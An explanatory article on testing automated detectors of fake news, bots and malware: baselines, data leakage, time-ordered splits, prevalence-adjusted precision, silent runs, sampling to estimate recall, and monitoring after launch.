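In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written and rated by users, like those on X, many of which are now written by AI. Ending the programme removed a source of professional verdicts for claim matching in the US. Meta says it still works with independent fact-checkers in the EU, who can rate content as false, partly false, altered or missing context. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, has agreed to advise on expanding user notes to other countries.

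Meta also began to use automated enforcement more selectively. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% since the change. Social Media Today objects that Meta was also taking less action against several kinds of harmful content and finding less of it before users reported it.

Both would happen if Meta had only raised its thresholds, so the fall in mistakes doesn't show that its detectors improved. The prevalence of most kinds of violation that Meta measures stayed about the same in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests that the lost recall did limited damage in those categories. But the prevalence of nudity or violent content is a poor guide to how much false news Facebook's users now see.

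## How can a detector be tested before it is trusted on a live stream?

The most reliable test is to run the detector on the live stream without acting on its output, then have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged items. A live trial takes weeks, so quicker tests should come first.

| Step | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the detector labels, what will happen to flagged items and what each kind of error costs | The detector does a different task from the one the platform needs |
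| 2. Compare it with trivial classifiers | The dataset is easy for reasons unrelated to the task |
| 3. Remove duplicates | The detector has memorised the answers |
| 4. Test on new sources, new events and later dates | The detector relies on publishers, stories or periods it saw in training |
| 5. Recalculate precision at the expected prevalence | False alarms outnumber correct flags |
| 6. Run it silently on the stream | Live data differ from the test data or arrive incomplete |
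| 7. Label samples of flagged and unflagged items | Live precision or recall is too low |
| 8. Keep testing after launch | Performance decays |

### How good does it need to be?

Operators should set the required performance before they see any results, because it depends on what they will do with flagged posts or accounts. Xiao and Mayer suggest also asking what signal the detector really uses, and whether somebody could easily avoid producing it.

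| Use | What the detector needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking posts for human review | Much higher precision than random selection, though it can still be low |
| Showing a post to fewer people until somebody reviews it | Moderate precision and fast review |
| Automatic removal | Very high precision and a working appeals process |
| Estimating prevalence | Accurately measured error rates, even if they are high |

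If one post in 400 is fake and a reviewer needs two minutes per post, a detector with 10% precision would cut the review time per fake found from about 13 hours to 20 minutes. Automatically removing every post it flagged would delete nine genuine posts for every fake.

### Trivial baselines and leakage

Three useful baselines are a classifier that uses only metadata, one that applies a single yes-or-no rule, and one trained on 2% of the data. If any of them comes within a few points of the detector's score, that score is weak evidence that the detector has learned the intended task. At least one baseline comes this close on ISOT and several bot datasets.

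Verma also shuffled the labels at random and reran the whole pipeline. ROC-AUC was 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected with random labels. A score well above 0.5 would have revealed a mistake in the code.

Checking which features most influence a detector can explain a suspiciously good result. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, 2020) trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. One of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. When both kinds of app came from Google Play, recall fell from 96% to 85%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

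A harsher version of this test swaps the sources of the two classes. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five malware detectors on data in which the harmless and malicious apps came from different markets. F1 was between 0.81 and 0.94 on similar data, but below 0.1 when the markets were swapped. The same test for a fake-news detector could use false stories from normally reliable outlets and true ones from unreliable outlets.

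Researchers should remove duplicates and near-copies before splitting the data. Live streams also contain copies, but a simple lookup can catch them, so it makes sense to score them separately. The split should come before any other processing. Arp and colleagues often found researchers calculating TF-IDF weights over the whole dataset, which gives the model information about the test articles.

Such leaks are common in many fields. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields and identified eight types of leakage. When they re-examined studies that predict civil wars, every paper claiming that complex models beat logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models were not substantially better. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the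 papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose "model info sheets", on which researchers document how they ruled out each type of leakage.

### New sources, new events and later dates

No single train-test split is enough. For example, a time-ordered split of the ISOT dataset did not expose the reliance on house style. The detector should therefore be tested on unseen publishers or account groups, on unseen events and on later dates, first separately and then together if there is enough data.

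Malware researchers have worked out rules for the time-ordered test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *TESSERACT*, and Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested them on more data in an extended version:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless items must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell periods apart.
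- The share of malicious items in the test must match the share in real use.

Kan and colleagues applied these rules to Drebin, a malware detector. Its F1 was 0.85 when they trained and tested it on a random mix of apps from 2014 to 2018, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. The gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of time, because the second version had much less training data and they did not update it during the four test years.

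A detector's score also depends on which years are used for training and testing. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year's data and tested them on the next year's, for four pairs of years. On one dataset, the average F1 of a detector called MalScan was 0.42 for one pair and 0.83 for another. MalScan beat another detector, Drebin, on the latest pair and lost on the other three. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and the spread over several splits.

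### Prevalence and thresholds

The next step is to calculate precision from the measured recall and false-positive rate, using a range of plausible prevalences. Kan and colleagues showed how much an unrealistic share of malware in the test data can inflate a detector's score. A version of the malware detector Drebin trained on 90% malware had an F1 of 0.39 when malware made up 10% of the test data, and 0.80 when it made up 90%. They accept adjusting the share of malware in the training data to improve a detector, but not in the test data.

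The threshold also has to be fixed before the final test. Beskow and Carley, for example, lowered the threshold of one bot detector from 0.5 to 0.3, which raised its recall from 39% to 70% and reduced its precision only from 99% to 94%. But they chose the threshold and measured performance on the same 200 labelled accounts, so the new figures may be slightly too high. They could have avoided this by choosing the threshold on half the accounts and measuring performance on the other half.

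### A silent run

In a silent run, the detector scores live posts but nobody sees or acts on the scores. This can reveal problems that don't appear in tests on a fixed dataset, such as missing data, slow processing or large numbers of posts unrelated to news. The five-day pilot by Hounsel and colleagues was a silent run, in which the detector had a precision of 5%.

The operator should save each score with the post and the data available at the time of scoring. Recalculating the scores a month later could use reposts or account details from after the post appeared.

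A silent run can't show how people will respond once the detector starts to affect them. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an opponent who knows how the system works and looks for its weaknesses. A team could play this opponent before launch. Xiao and Mayer found only one paper on article classifiers that included a similar test, and accuracy in that test fell from over 80% to about 50%.

### Measuring precision and recall on live data

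Suppose that a detector scores 1,000,000 posts in a silent run and flags 2,000. Reviewers label 300 randomly chosen flagged posts and find that 240 are fake. Precision is then 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

So about 1,600 of the 2,000 flags are correct.

Recall is much harder to measure. Reviewers also label 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged posts and find one fake. The best estimate is that the detector missed about 1,000 fakes, which would make recall 1,600 / 2,600, or 62%. But the exact 95% binomial interval for one fake in 1,000 runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the detector could have missed anywhere from about 25 to 5,500 fakes, and recall could be anywhere from about 22% to 98%.

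A larger random sample would help, but labelling it would be slow. If reviewers labelled 100,000 unflagged posts and found 100 fakes, recall would be between about 57% and 66%. At two minutes per post, the labelling would take over 3,300 hours.

A cheaper approach is to sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed fakes are likely to be concentrated. With the same 1,000 labels, the results might look like this:

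| Unflagged posts | Total | Labelled | Fakes found | Estimated fakes missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 300 | 30 | 800 | about 550 to 1,100 |
| All others | 990,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 5,200 |

Each group needs its own estimate, because pooling them would give 30 fakes in 1,000 labels, or 3%, and suggest that the detector had missed about 30,000 fakes.

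Adding up the limits for the two groups puts recall between about 20% and 75%. The sample now contains 30 missed fakes instead of one, which rules out very high recall. The lower limit on recall hardly changes, because it depends on the 990,000 posts with low scores. Reviewers would have to label about 7,300 of those posts without finding a fake to bring the upper limit on the number of fakes in that group below 500.

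If the detector actually missed 800 fakes just below the threshold and 200 elsewhere, the estimate of missed fakes would have a standard error of about 1,000 posts with uniform sampling and 550 with this method. Uniform sampling would need about 3,300 labels to bring its standard error down to 550.

Besides dividing up the remaining posts by their low scores, reviewers could sample more heavily from those that users have reported or that a different detector has flagged. They still need to label some of the other posts, because users and both detectors might miss a new kind of fake.

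These calculations assume that the labels are correct. If reviewers mistakenly label one genuine post in 1,000 as fake, they would find about one "fake" in the unflagged sample even if the detector had missed no fakes. A second reviewer should therefore check every fake found there. Mixing flagged and unflagged posts also helps, because reviewers who know how the detector classified a post may be inclined to agree with it.

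Posts that are hard to label have to stay in the sample. Arp and colleagues warn that removing test items with uncertain labels biases the result. If reviewers confirm 240 of the 300 flagged posts and can't decide about another 30, precision in the sample could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

The detector in this example would work very well for human review, since reviewers would find a fake every two and a half minutes. But it would be a poor choice for automatic removal, because on a platform with 100,000 posts a minute it would delete about 58,000 genuine posts a day. The operator could raise the threshold and sample again. Finding no false positives in about 300 labelled flags would be good evidence that precision is at least 99%.

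### Test-then-train evaluation

A detector that the operator keeps updating needs a test that includes the updates. In test-then-train evaluation, each new post is test data before it becomes training data:

1. The current model scores the new posts, and the operator saves the scores.
2. When the labels arrive, the operator compares them with the saved scores.
3. The operator adds the labelled posts to the training data and updates the model, which then scores the next posts.

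This procedure produces a performance figure for every week or month, and no post can influence the model that scores it. Researchers can also run it on old data by processing the posts in date order.

A researcher who replays old data has to hide each label until the date it became available. If fact-checkers take three weeks to label a post, the model that scores posts in week 10 can train only on posts from week 6 or earlier, because the labels for week 7 arrive during week 10. Training on everything posted up to week 9 would use labels that nobody had at the time.

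The operator also has to wait until week 13 to calculate the detector's performance for week 10. An earlier figure, based on the labels available so far, could be misleading because fact-checkers may finish the easy cases first. In the meantime, the operator can watch for sudden changes in the share of posts flagged, the distribution of scores or the amount of missing data.

Labels can change after they arrive. Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until they are stable, and Chow and colleagues cite research showing that malware labels settle within a year. Waiting that long to update a fake-news detector would leave it badly out of date. A reasonable compromise is to train on early labels, keep a record of them, and recalculate past performance figures when labels are corrected.

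### Monitoring after launch

The same sampling should continue once the detector is in use. Reviewers need to keep labelling randomly chosen unflagged posts, because labels from flagged posts alone would not show what the detector misses. If the platform removes posts automatically, it also has to keep copies for the reviewers.

Small samples can cause false alarms. If reviewers label 100 flagged posts a week and precision is really 80%, the weekly figure will usually be between 72% and 88%, so one week at 73% is no reason to retrain. Four such weeks in a row would be strong evidence of a decline. A fall in recall will take longer to notice, because a weekly sample of unflagged posts may contain only one or two fakes.

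### Have researchers adopted these checks?

Many researchers know about these problems, but there is less evidence that they have changed how they work. Arp and colleagues compiled a checklist of ten common mistakes and found at least three in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information that would not be available in practice. More than half had no realistic test outside the laboratory. The 30 papers were chosen as examples, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. However, 92% of the authors who replied to a survey agreed that laboratory-only tests are common.

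The checklist is now standard advice in the field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment and describes this as a better use of a week than extra tuning.

Chow and colleagues found less progress in practice. Of the 42 Android malware datasets they examined, researchers had tested only seven on more than one time split, and 40 broke at least three of the paper's five recommendations. The second figure is a harsh measure of adoption because several of the recommendations were new and many of the datasets were old.

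Many security conferences now invite researchers to submit their code and data for checking. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is still voluntary and that rerunning the code often misses flaws in a study's design. For example, if a detector's test data leaked into its training data, rerunning the code will produce the same high score.

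Heye and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to look for the ten mistakes on the checklist. It detected seven of them with an F1 above 0.92. But they tested it on the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had already labelled, which is too few to show how well it would work on new submissions.
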